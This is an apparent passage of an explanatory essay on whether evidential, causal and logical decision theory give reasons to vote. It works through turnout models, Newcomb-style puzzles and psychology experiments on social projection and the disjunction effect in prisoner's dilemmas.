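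A purely selfish follower of EDT doesn't count the time other people lose by voting. Her candidate's chance of winning is 50 points higher given that she votes, which is worth $50 to her, and her own trip costs $30, so she votes. Under CDT, her vote is worth only a tenth of a cent to her. The similarity argument therefore strengthens the case for voting far more for selfish people than for unselfish ones, for whom the causal argument already justifies voting in a close race.

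The selfish voter needs a big cohort, though. In the even race, voting is worth $30 to her only if it raises her candidate's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which takes about 34,000 perfectly correlated votes. With a cohort of 100, voting is worth about ten cents. However large the cohort, her gain can't exceed $100, which is how much more a certain victory is worth to her than a certain defeat.

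When every member has the same costs and benefits, a selfish voter reaches the same decision whether she counts only her own or the whole cohort's. The 200,000 members gain $50 each, or $10 million in total, and spend $6 million. The two methods can give different answers when costs vary. Suppose she lives next door to the polling place and loses only $5 by voting, but the average member loses $60. Under selfish EDT she votes, because her $50 gain exceeds her $5 cost. Counted across the cohort, voting costs $12 million and brings only $10 million in benefits, so by that method they should all stay home.

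It's not obvious why a selfish person should weigh the gains and losses of her whole cohort. LDT is a theory about which decisions are linked, and it doesn't by itself give her a reason to care about a stranger's bus journey. One possible answer is that the members share a rule with a cut-off, such as voting if the trip is shorter than a certain length. She would then vote, and the members with long journeys would not. Yudkowsky mentions something like this, but doubts that anyone could easily extract such a cut-off from the way large numbers of people actually decide.

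### Is this magical thinking?

*Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, a blog post, illustrates the charge of magical thinking with a hypothetical. Forecasters have found one American, the "bellwether voter," whose decision to vote or stay home has matched the election result 99% of the time. Shortly before the polls close, the voter is at home in a state where the race isn't tight. It is raining, a pizza is on its way, and nearly everyone else has already voted. If the voter goes out to vote, the Yellow Party has almost certainly won, and if not, the Purple Party has. Voting for that reason looks like "magical thinking and delusions of grandeur," or even a belief in backwards causation. In the end the voter votes out of civic duty, without solving the puzzle.

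Magical thinking is normally a mistake about causes, like believing that a dance brings rain. A follower of EDT need not make that mistake. She can agree that her going to the polls causes nobody else to go, and that most of the ballots have already been cast. Yudkowsky gives a similar reply for LDT. He argues that saying its followers act *as if* their choices had magical effects assumes that a rational person must base choices on their physical effects, which is the point in dispute.

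A stronger objection from critics is that the bellwether is managing the news, or acting to get a good sign instead of a good result. Suppose she could find out who had won before leaving the house. Whether it was Yellow or Purple, she would have no reason to vote and would stay home. It seems strange, then, that she should vote merely because she doesn't yet know who won.

An evidentialist can answer that her choice was evidence about the result only until she learned the result, so it's no surprise that learning it changes what she should do. The rest of the dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem, and using an election as the example doesn't settle it. The similarity argument isn't magical thinking, but it can't persuade anyone who rejects both EDT and LDT.

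A follower of logical decision theory (LDT) might stay home. The forecasters' model uses traits such as hair colour and star sign, and a match on those traits is not evidence that two people reason alike. Only people who were weighing the rain against the election much as she was would give her a reason to go out and vote.

EDT also has a consequence that LDT seems to avoid. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes an undecided voter who picks candidates more or less at random and finds that she always picks the loser. Suppose she now wants Daisy to beat Donald. If her record is good evidence about the next election, Daisy is more likely to win given that she votes for Donald, so under EDT she should vote for Donald to get the good news about Daisy. The paper accepts this as odd but unsurprising, and points out that few people could be in her position. If one person in a group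 of ten always votes against the other nine, each of those nine still agrees with eight others. EDT would therefore rarely give this advice, but critics mean exactly this sort of case when they object to "managing the news", since she votes for the worse candidate because she wants the better one to win.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT's answer on voting, which is not to vote, is correct on the assumptions that philosophers usually make. Neal adds that those assumptions rule out most people's actual motives for voting. Newcomb's problem is different, in Neal's view, if the predictor works by simulating the chooser's thoughts almost perfectly. The chooser then can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation, so Neal argues that even a follower of CDT should take one box.

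## How much does one person's choice say about others' choices?

A voter who takes her cohort into account has to estimate how many more of its members will vote given that she votes than given that she stays home. Her decision is important evidence about the election if the difference is in the thousands, but if it is close to zero, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) lead to the same choice.

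A simple model shows what the number depends on. Suppose she belongs to a cohort of 10,000 people who support the same candidate, and she doesn't know what fraction of them will vote. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like counts of people. Her beliefs are roughly those of someone who has already seen *a* members of the cohort vote and *b* members stay home, so she expects a turnout of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

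She then treats her own decision as one more observation, as psychologists find that people often do. Given that she votes, she expects a turnout of (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) among the rest. Given that she abstains, she expects a/(a + b + 1). The difference is 1/(a + b + 1). There are 9,999 other members, so with her own ballot included, her vote is worth this many votes as news:

1 + 9,999/(a + b + 1)

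If a is 6 and b is 4, she starts out expecting 60% of the cohort to vote. If she votes, she expects 7/11 of the others (63.6%) to vote, and if she abstains, she expects 6/11 (54.5%). The difference is 9.1 percentage points, which is 909 people, or 910 votes including hers.

| a + b | Her uncertainty about turnout (standard deviation) | Difference her decision makes to expected turnout | Worth of her vote as news |
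|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 9.1 points | 910 votes |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 11 votes |
| 100,000 | 0.15 points | 0.001 points | 1.1 votes |

The table shows screening off, where information she already has makes her own choice uninformative about what others do. Her choice is one more observation, which adds a lot to ten observations but almost nothing to 100,000.

In a bigger cohort, her vote is evidence about more people's votes, but there is a limit to how much this can help her candidate. Suppose the race is even and depends entirely on the cohort's turnout, which she can forecast with a standard deviation of three points. Her decision then changes the turnout she expects by 0.375 points, an eighth of a standard deviation. That changes her candidate's chance of winning by about five percentage points, whether the cohort has ten thousand members or ten million. If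 other things also affect the result, the change is smaller.

The selfish voter gains $100 if her candidate wins and loses $30 worth of time by voting. Raising her candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points is therefore worth only $5 to her. Even in the first row of the table, she could gain at most about $25, which is less than the $30 she loses. She came out ahead with a cohort of 200,000 only because all of them were certain to do as she did.

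An unselfish voter in a safe state needs much less. Suppose 10,000 members of a New Jersey voter's cohort live in Pennsylvania, and a + b is 1,000. She should expect ten more votes there if she votes than if she doesn't. At the early estimate of 1 in 3.4 million per vote, those ten have about a 1 in 340,000 chance of deciding the presidency, far better than the 1 in 28 million for a random American's own ballot. If a + b is 100,000, she should expect only a tenth of a vote, and the chance drops to 1 in 34 million.

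### Do polls and past turnout settle the matter?

Some supporters of logical decision theory (LDT) think that screening off defeats the evidentialist case for voting. By election day, a voter has probably seen similar people vote in earlier elections, read statistics about them or heard a friend say how she will vote. These LDT supporters compare the voter to someone facing a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If the chooser can already see the million, taking only one box gives her no further evidence that it is there, so under EDT she takes both.

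But even complete records of past turnout leave this year's turnout uncertain. Suppose our voter knows exactly how many of the 10,000 voted in each of the last ten elections, and the rate typically moved three points up or down from one election to the next. Her records cover 100,000 decisions, yet she is still uncertain about this year's rate by about three points. That corresponds to an a + b of roughly 270, which means her estimate of turnout should be just under 40 votes higher if she votes than if she abstains.

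*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* further replies that data about other people can also reveal that their decisions are correlated with one's own. For example, a poll might show that they are weighing the same considerations.

Suppose the cohort's turnout is 45% in dull years and 75% in exciting ones, and that each kind of year is equally likely. If the voter is a typical member, her voting rather than abstaining is evidence of about 940 more votes from the cohort. Now suppose she looks up her own record and finds good reason to think that she always votes in exciting years and never in dull ones. She can then infer from her decision which kind of year it is, so her voting is evidence of about 3,000 more votes. Learning about her own record has made her choice stronger evidence of what the others will do.

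Data on how many people will vote this year make her choice less informative about theirs, while data on how closely she resembles them can make it more informative. The paper also points out that many voters have never seen most of this evidence, so it can't affect what they should do given their own beliefs. In a presidential election, even well-informed voters are usually unsure about several swing states.

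### Does a voter already know her own motives?

A voter can also notice what she wants and how much she wants it, which is information no pollster can collect. According to the tickle defence, this information alone may be enough to screen off her choice, meaning that the choice itself gives her no further evidence about how others will vote.

Philosophers developed the defence for the smoking case, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes the version by Ellery Eells, who held that a common cause can affect what a person does only through her beliefs and desires. The lesion gives her an urge, or "tickle," to smoke. Once she notices the urge, she already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds none. She can therefore follow EDT and smoke. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, argued instead that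 a person comes to anticipate her own choice as she deliberates, so making it gives her no new evidence.

The defence can be applied to a voter who notices, on a wet evening, that the rain annoys her and that her candidate only mildly interests her. She concludes that turnout among people like her will be low. Whether she then goes out to vote may tell her nothing more about them.

How much a voter can learn from her own choice about others with the same motives depends on why such people sometimes act differently. If the reason is private, such as a flat tyre, her choice is no evidence about anyone else's. But two people who are equally annoyed by the rain and equally interested in the candidate still have to decide whether voting is worth getting wet for. If they weigh such things alike, one person's decision is evidence about the other's, beyond what their motives alone provide.

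*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists two exceptions to the defence that fit this case. The defence can fail if an agent can't model itself well enough to introspect, or if the agent considers itself one of a class who decide by a similar procedure. Few voters know their own minds perfectly, and the similarity argument starts from the assumption that a voter belongs to such a class.

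An evidentialist who uses the tickle defence to permit smoking therefore has to explain why it doesn't also make her vote uninformative about other people's votes. She can answer that the lesion is linked to her urge to smoke but not to how she reasons about it, whereas the voters in her cohort reason as she does. This answer is close to LDT, which treats the lesion and the predictor differently for similar reasons.

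Another objection, made in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), is that the defence "only solves the problem by dismissing it." If a chooser knows her own beliefs and desires, she knows everything the predictor could have used, so she knows the prediction and is not in a Newcomb problem. But this dismissal would matter a great deal for voting, because if real voters know themselves well enough never to face a Newcomb problem, the evidentialist argument doesn't apply to them, even if it is valid.

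Self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree, however. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict a homeowner's behaviour and knows whether her house has termites. The blackmailer writes to her only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites, though paying has no effect on whether it does. Under EDT she pays, however well she knows her own motives, because the letter links whether the house has termites to the payment itself. Nothing in an ordinary election links one person's act to other people's so closely, so the tickle defence is more likely to work there.

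### How many people decide in the same way?

Polls do less to weaken the LDT argument for voting, because a follower of LDT counts everyone who shares her decision procedure, even if she already knows what they will do. But she needs to know who they are, and there may be very few of them.

A cyclist who has read about LDT might decide whether to wear a helmet in two steps. She first compares the annoyance with the risk to herself, then multiplies the stakes by the number of people who decide in the same way. Hardly anyone else takes the second step, so if deciding "in the same way" includes taking it, that number is tiny. Voters who rely on LDT have the same problem.

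Even people who do take the second step may differ in other ways. Two cyclists might get their accident figures from different sources, and nobody has a rule for deciding whether that puts them in different cohorts. People also vary in how much risk they tolerate, which ethical views they hold and how much they trust others, any of which can affect a decision. On the most sceptical view, the cohort for a typical human decision includes almost no one besides the person making it, so following LDT would lead to the same choice as following CDT.

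One reply, from *Notes on can you control the past*, is that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only that both players have the same decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind." Two voters might share just a short piece of ordinary reasoning. Each feels put off by the rain, decides that rain is a poor excuse, and votes. Neither needs to have heard of LDT, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that the theory only removes an objection to voting.

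The reply is sound but incomplete. The objection depends on people having to share explicit cohort reasoning, and they may not have to. But if the theory only helps someone rejoin an existing cohort, that cohort still has to be large, and the reply doesn't show that it is.

In *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, a Swede who had never voted decides to do so on evidential grounds. The writer's choice is evidence about near-duplicates in other places, where "no one votes because everyone reasons as I do." If the writer votes, the near-duplicates probably do too. This argument gets around the shortage of like-minded neighbours, but the writer has to believe that the near-duplicates exist and has to care about their elections. The argument also gives no reason to expect any votes in Sweden beyond the writer's own.

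It is also unclear how alike two procedures must be. Some differences clearly don't matter. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an online discussion, includes an example of twins who are computer programs. One is written in C and the other in an imaginary version of C that swaps capital and small letters, and they are in rooms of different colours. If one twin assumes that its own procedure outputs "cooperate", it can conclude that the other twin cooperates too, because the other program is an exact translation.

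People don't all reason in the same way. Suppose two voters give the same weight to the rain and the stakes, but one also worries about leaving her dog alone. If the first decides to go, LDT could treat the second as going too, as somewhat more likely to go, or as unaffected. The second option seems sensible and would be easy to use if we had the numbers. If 1% of the 10,000 share the deciding step and the rest are unaffected, a voter is in effect choosing for about 101 people, including herself. But there is no agreed way to find that percentage. A correlation measured in a survey isn't enough, because it could come from something like a lesion or a star sign, and LDT ignores such correlations. The difficulty is smaller for copies of one AI system, because they run the same program.

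EDT can at least use ordinary statistics. In practice it badly needs them, because nobody knows how much a citizen's own decision to vote should change the turnout she expects from others, given what she already knows.

### What if her opponents turn out too?

*Politics as charity* (Shulman 2010) likens voting to a charitable donation, with a value that depends on the policies an extra vote might change. A follower of EDT might multiply this value by the number of people whose decisions to vote correlate with hers, but some of them may vote for the other candidate.

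How much a voter's choice indicates about other people's choices depends on why she hesitates to vote. If she is tempted to stay at home because of the weather, people on both sides probably face the same temptation, and her decision to vote is a sign that both will resist it. If she hesitates because her candidate is uninspiring, her decision is stronger evidence about her own side than about the other. A policy could also bring out both sides for opposite reasons. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a plan for more redistributive taxation, which some people might vote to support and others to stop.

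The paper replies that the extra votes are unlikely to cancel exactly. That is true, but if she has no idea which side will gain more, her side's expected net gain is still zero. Her best reason for expecting her own side to gain more is that she belongs to it, and so is probably more like its supporters than like its opponents.

Near-cancellation can also be worse than no correlation. In the even race among a million people, suppose the better candidate is worth $100 to each of them and voting takes $30 worth of time. If a + b is 10, one person's decision to vote comes with 909 extra votes on her side. If it also comes with 909 extra votes on the other side, 1,819 people, including her, give up $30 each, or $54,570 in total, for one net vote worth $1,000. An unselfish follower of EDT should therefore stay at home, while an unselfish follower of CDT should vote, because she counts only her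 own $30 and her own ballot.

Even an imperfect match can produce this result. In the example, voting stops being worthwhile once opponents match more than about 94% of the extra votes on her side. If they match 80%, her side gains about 183 net votes, worth $183,000, at a cost of about $49,000 in people's time, so she should vote.

Political polarisation makes the balance hard to estimate. As people sort themselves into parties whose members live in different places and hold different beliefs, a voter becomes more like others on her own side, but whatever motivates her side to vote may also motivate the other. The paper leaves open which effect is larger. It also considers minorities whose members agree with one another and disagree with the majority on most issues. If a member's staying at home is evidence that a few allies and a larger number of opponents will do the same, EDT recommends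 that she stay at home.

### Can a vote be bad news about other voters?

A person's choices might also be negatively correlated with those of her own side, like those of an undecided voter who always picks the loser. But if every pair of people in a cohort is equally correlated, there is a limit to how negative the correlation can be, which for 10,000 people is −1/9,999.

As a limiting case, suppose a voter learns that exactly 6,000 of the 10,000 will vote, but not which 6,000. If she votes, 5,999 others do, and if she stays at home, 6,000 others do. The total is the same either way, so her voting is not evidence of a higher or lower total. Under EDT she therefore has no reason to vote, even though CDT would count her own ballot as an extra vote.

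A person's vote is strong evidence that her candidate will lose only if she differs from the rest of the group, and a record of picking losers is weak evidence that she does. Someone who chooses between two candidates by tossing a coin has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the loser eight times in a row. Among a million such voters, about 3,900 would have that record by luck, and their next choice would be no evidence of who will win.

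She would have better grounds for treating her choices as a contrary sign if she could explain the pattern, for example, if she dislikes front-runners and always votes against whoever leads the polls. But then she has seen the polls before she votes, so she already knows who is likely to win, and her reaction to them gives her no further evidence.

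## Do people treat their own choices as evidence about others?

The evidentialist argument describes how a voter could reason. Real people reason this way only if they expect others to choose as they do and that expectation affects their own choice. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* treats these as separate questions. The evidence is much better on the first question than on the second.

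Psychologists call the expectation that others will choose as we do social projection, and they first studied it as the "false consensus effect." In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused guessed that 33% would. In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the effect and found it reliable and moderate in size.

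Some projection is sound inference, although the word "false" suggests a mistake. Suppose a student thinks every percentage of others willing to wear the board is equally likely, so *a* and *b* are both 1 in the previous section's Beta model. If she agrees to wear it, she should expect two-thirds of the others to agree, and if she refuses, one-third. That is a gap of 33 percentage points, and the gap between the real students who agreed and those who refused was 29. So they projected about as much as they should have if they knew almost nothing else about their fellow students. They presumably knew a bit more, in which case they projected too much.

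*Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports an argument that even a sample of one person, oneself, deserves some weight: if it deserved none, a sample of any size would deserve none, since each further observation adds only one more.

### Does the choice or the expectation come first?

Players in the prisoner's dilemma also seem to expect others to choose as they do. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) cites several experiments in which players chose a move and predicted their opponent's. Defectors were more likely than cooperators to predict defection. Since both groups faced the same pool of opponents, the cooperators were too optimistic, the defectors were too pessimistic, or both.

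A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would show this pattern, but so would other people. *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* argues that many players are glad to cooperate as long as the other player does. Such a player starts with an expectation about the other's move, perhaps because she trusts people in general, and then makes the same move herself. An evidential reasoner would instead base her expectation on her own choice. Wishful thinking might also produce the pattern, if a defector decides first and then persuades herself that the other player would have defected anyway.

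Some psychologists think that people who project their own choices onto others can hardly avoid reasoning evidentially. A player who expects the other to match whatever she does only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and she prefers mutual cooperation. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* argues that once she uses projection to make predictions, she can't ignore it when she decides. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* replies that such reasoning may explain what people do without making it rational, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would agree.

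In *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, Berger (2018) used a simple one-shot game with two options to directly test a formal theory of how projecting players should behave, and found no evidence of social projection. Standard theory predicts that players in this type of game will choose at random between the options, so the result may not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. It does suggest that people don't project in every game.

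### Cold water and the voter's illusion

A better test changes what a person's choice would indicate without changing its effects. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports two such experiments, the second about voting.

In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold circulating water, exercised, and then put the arm back in. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes, the experimenters had led them to believe that there are two types of heart and that people with one type fall ill more often and die younger. They told half the students that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the other half the opposite. In both groups, tolerance changed in the direction supposedly linked to a long life.

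Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't change anyone's heart, so the students seem to have been acting to get good news about their hearts. But EDT doesn't quite recommend this. If a student knows that she is enduring the cold to get a good result, the extra seconds are a sign of effort and only weak evidence about her heart, which is the tickle defence again. The result can reassure her only if she doesn't notice what she is doing, so Quattrone and Tversky described the behaviour as self-deception.

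Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people can fool themselves like this only if the situation is vague enough for them to see the same act either as something they are doing deliberately or as something they merely observe about themselves. This is easy with how long an arm can bear the cold, but hard with going to a polling station. The cold-water experiment is therefore good evidence of wishful thinking, but it is weak evidence that people coordinate, because it involved no other people whose choices the student could infer.

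The election experiment addresses the question more directly. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides an election. According to Wikisum, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a country where Party A and Party B each have four million supporters and another four million people support neither.

- In one version, the non-aligned voters decide the election. Supporters of the two parties turn out at equal rates.
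- In the other, the non-aligned voters split evenly, so the party that gets more of its own supporters to the polls wins.

One student's ballot had the same causal effect in both versions, but it was stronger evidence about the result in the second. In the first version, high turnout among Party A's supporters comes with high turnout among Party B's, and the two cancel out. In the second, a student who votes because of motives she shares with other Party A supporters has some reason to expect them to vote too, and so to expect her party to win.

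More students said they would vote when they read the second version. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion, because a private decision to vote can't cause anyone else to vote.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that voters reason from their own choice, but it has two weaknesses. First, the second version of the story also tells supporters that their party is relying on them. A student who believes in helping her party could respond to that without inferring anything about anyone else. Second, the election was imaginary, and Wikisum's writer saw no reason to think people would act in a real election the way they say they would on a questionnaire.

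People may also believe their vote will help regardless of what other people do. In two studies published in 2004, Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger distinguished this belief, which they called the belief in personal relevance, from projection, the belief that if I vote, other supporters of my candidate probably will too. They found support for both. The belief in personal relevance could be wishful thinking or an overestimate of the chance that one vote decides the election, and it would survive if the voter learned that nobody else decides as she does. A survey that only asks people whether their vote makes a difference can't distinguish the two beliefs.

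### What if a player knows the other's move?

If someone cooperates because she sees her choice as evidence about the other player's, she should lose that reason once she learns what the other player did. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared one-shot prisoner's dilemmas where players knew the other's move with ones where they didn't. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, compared with 37% when they didn't know.

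This behaviour seems to violate what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle, by which you should defect without knowing the other player's move if you would defect after learning that she cooperated and also after learning that she defected. A follower of EDT would reply that the principle assumes your choice is no evidence about hers, which is false when the two of you are similar. Followers of EDT can therefore cooperate when they don't know the other player's move and defect when they do, without being inconsistent.

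*AMAC*, a blog post, takes the numbers as strong evidence that people reason this way. It points out that people who cooperate out of fairness should do so most often when they know the other player has cooperated. But players cooperated less than half as often in that case as when they didn't know the other player's choice. Daley and Sadowski also think the result rules out the standard theories in which players care about each other's payoffs or return kindness for kindness.

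Shafir and Tversky themselves gave a different explanation. They thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility. A player who knows the other's move can easily see, with one comparison, that defecting is better for them. Without that knowledge, the player has to make two comparisons and notice that defecting is better in both cases, which many players don't do. Shafir and Tversky also wrote of "quasi-magical thinking," in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can.

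A later experiment gives this explanation some support. In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, Croson (1999) asked players to guess the other player's move instead of telling them what it was. A player who guesses that her opponent will cooperate still doesn't know, so her own choice should be nearly as informative as before, and an evidential reasoner should keep cooperating. Yet according to figures from Croson's study in Moreira and Wichert (2016), *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, 33% of players who expected defection and 68% of those who expected cooperation cooperated, compared with 70% of those who made no guess. If the guesses were evenly divided, about 50% of the players who guessed cooperated. Perhaps thinking about the other player's move is enough to make some people see the case for defecting.

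Moreira and Wichert's table also includes later studies by Li and Taplin, Busemeyer and colleagues, and Hristova and Grinberg. The most recent replication is *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026). The table below gives the percentage of players who cooperated. The last column best distinguishes evidential reasoning from reciprocity, because its values should be negative if players like to return favours. In Croson's row, the "known" moves are the players' own guesses.

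| Study | Known defection | Known cooperation | Unknown | Unknown minus known cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% | 21 points |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% | 2 points |
| Li and Taplin | 18% | 23% | 28% | 5 points |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% | 18 points |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 3% | 7% | 12% | 5 points |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 20% | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

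The difference goes in the same direction in every study, but it is much smaller in four of them than in the original. It can also reverse: Daley and Sadowski mention an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which players played the one-shot game repeatedly, and knowing that the other had cooperated no longer reduced cooperation. Daley and Sadowski suggest that uninterrupted repetition may make players think more about reciprocity.

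The 2026 replication used 72 Chinese students, after excluding 19 for answering too uniformly or too fast. Each played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition, with slightly different payoffs every time. The students believed they faced a new anonymous opponent each round, but there were no opponents. The 6-point difference was statistically clear.

The researchers also used response times to separate a player's initial leaning from the pull she feels while she thinks. Their model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, from a starting point that may already favour one option. The initial leaning towards cooperation was about the same whether the other player's move was unknown or known to be cooperation, and it was weaker after a known defection. The pull towards defecting was weaker when the move was unknown than when the other player was known to have cooperated. Both explanations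 predict this difference, so it doesn't help to choose between them. An evidential reasoner feels less pull because she takes her similarity to the other player into account, and a confused player feels less because she hasn't fully seen why defecting benefits her.

### Do people think they influence each other?

Some players may believe, or half believe, that their choice influences the other player's. In a single game with simultaneous moves, such a player behaves exactly like a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT). Daley and Sadowski make this point about their own theory, in which players act as if choosing a move made the other player more likely to choose it too. Daley and Sadowski treat this reasoning as an error, but their mathematics would be the same if the players were using sound evidential reasoning.

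The order of moves can help show whether people treat their choices as evidence about others or feel that they can influence them. Suppose two players move one after the other, and neither sees the other's choice. A player who feels that she can influence the other should cooperate more when she moves first, because the other's choice hasn't happened yet. The order should not matter to a player who treats her choice as evidence, since similar people decide alike in either order.

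Daley and Sadowski report that Morris and colleagues ran this comparison in 1998 and found more cooperation among players who moved first. The finding counts against evidential reasoning as a full explanation. It fits an older finding that people bet more before a chance event than after it, when the outcome is settled but they don't yet know it.

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer coined the term "illusion of control" for cases where people act as if their choices could influence chance outcomes, but newer work makes such illusions look rarer. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether having a choice makes people feel more likely to get what they want. It rarely did, unless the choice really improved their chances. In the exceptions, participants already believed that equivalent options were different. It would therefore be a mistake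 to assume that people easily come to believe they control chance outcomes. But the experiments tested the effect of having a choice, not the effect of moving first, so the timing result could still be right.

### How strong would the link have to be?

The size of the projection matters as well. Daley and Sadowski describe each player by a number α, the probability she gives to the other player simply matching her move. With probability 1 − α, the other decides independently, and then cooperates with probability *q*. Using the payoffs T, R, P and S from the start, her two options are worth:

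- Cooperate: αR + (1 − α)[*q*R + (1 − *q*)S]
- Defect: αP + (1 − α)[*q*T + (1 − *q*)P]

She cooperates if α(R − P) is greater than (1 − α)[*q*(T − R) + (1 − *q*)(P − S)]. The left side is what she gains from a match, and the right side is what she loses by cooperating with an independent opponent.

This α is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, minus the probability given that she defects. It therefore equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1) in the Beta model, which we can use to work out how much projection is reasonable. A player who considers every cooperation rate equally likely has an α of one-third.

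An α of one-third is too low to justify cooperating under EDT with Hofstadter's prizes of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If *q* is one-half, α has to exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. At one-third, a player expects $2.00 from cooperating and $2.33 from defecting. So even someone who knows nothing about the other players, and projects as much as that ignorance justifies, should defect under EDT if she cares only about her own winnings.

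Ilan Fischer, a psychologist, has proposed that people follow a rule of this kind. In Fischer's theory, a player cooperates if she thinks the chance that the other will choose as she does is greater than

(T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

For Hofstadter's prizes, this threshold is 5/7, the same as EDT gives. In 2009, Fischer reported experiments in which perceived similarity predicted cooperation in one-shot games, as the theory says it should. This evidence comes closer than most to showing that people reason from their own choices, because the theory predicts how much similarity a player needs in each game. But people also tend to like and trust those who seem similar to them, and may cooperate for that reason. A study would have to vary similarity and payoffs together to distinguish a threshold from the effects of liking and trust.

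Cooperation falls as the payoffs favor defection more. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, cited by Daley and Sadowski, 60% of players cooperated when defecting paid only slightly more, and 23% when it paid much more. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is 1 and mutual defection is 0, T was 1.25 and S was −0.25 in the first game, and T was 5 and S was −1 in the second. Cooperating in the first game requires an α above 0.2. In the second, it requires an α above about 0.63 if players correctly expect 77% of independent opponents to defect.

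An α of 0.2 is easy to justify, since it is correct for a player whose information about others is equivalent to about four observations. An α of 0.63 corresponds to less than one observation, and a player could justify it only with something like Hofstadter's conviction that all good reasoners reach the same answer. It seems more likely that most of the 23% had another motive, such as a norm of cooperation or concern for the other player.

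The 2026 replication of Shafir and Tversky's experiment suggests the same. With its average payoffs, the threshold in Fischer's formula is 0.80, which corresponds to an α of 0.60 if *q* is one-half. Few strangers could reasonably expect to be that alike, yet the students cooperated 36% of the time when they didn't know the other's move. They also cooperated 30% of the time when they knew the other had cooperated, even though evidential reasoning gives no reason to cooperate in that case. If evidential reasoning played a part, it was probably only in the six-point difference between these rates.

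Hofstadter's postal game with friends shows that a cooperation rate establishes little by itself. Six of the 20 friends (30%) cooperated, which is close to the rate in many experiments, but at least two of the six had not used his argument. Hofstadter had no comparison group of friends who knew what the others had sent, so the game can't show how many of the other four would have defected if they had known.

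## Is this why people vote?

In 1991 the political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed that evidential decision theory (EDT) explains why so many people vote. Philosophers mostly ask whether the existence of similar voters is a good reason to vote. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes that Grafstein's theory describes what real voters do, so evidence about turnout can count for or against it.

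The theory assumes that voters belong to groups whose members have a lot in common, and that each voter knows her own choice is evidence about what the others will do. In a later book, Grafstein assumes that she follows the EDT rule, comparing her candidate's chance of winning given that she votes with the chance given that she abstains. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of anonymous notes on the 1991 article, Grafstein proves that such voters would turn out at about the rates we see in real elections.

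In the standard pivotal-voter model, turnout depends on the chance that a single ballot decides the result. If many people vote, that chance is tiny, so people should drop out until so few are left that each vote matters. In Grafstein's account, voters have a reason not to drop out, because a voter who decides to stay home must expect more of her group to stay home too.

The link between voters has to be strong for this to work. A moderate link didn't justify the trip for the selfish voter in the earlier example, so Grafstein's theory holds only if selfish voters are more alike than in that example, know less about one another, or have more at stake.

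Grafstein illustrates the link with someone who wants to meet a colleague on the colleague's way to work. If the two have similar tastes, she should wait on the route she would choose herself. Dowding, in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, objects that voting is properly compared to going for a walk to get the colleague to go for one too. But a follower of EDT already agrees that voting doesn't cause similar people to vote.

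Wikisum's notes raise a harder problem, which resembles the tickle defence. If a voter feels like staying at home but overrides the feeling and votes, why should she think the others will override theirs? Grafstein argues that a rational agent can't expect to act out of character, since "a change of type is not something an agent simply wills into existence." But if her type settles what she will do, it is hard to see how evidential reasoning could lead her to vote. Dowding adds that someone who tries to exploit her similarity to other voters becomes less like them, unless they reason in the same strange way.

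### Do voters overestimate their chance of deciding?

Perhaps people use the pivotal-voter calculation but get the probability wrong. Duffy and Tavits tested this in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* by splitting groups of 20 students into two teams of ten. In every round, each student could buy a token for 18 cents. Everyone on the team that bought more tokens received $1, including those who hadn't bought one. The instructions never mentioned voting, so civic duty shouldn't have affected anyone's choice.

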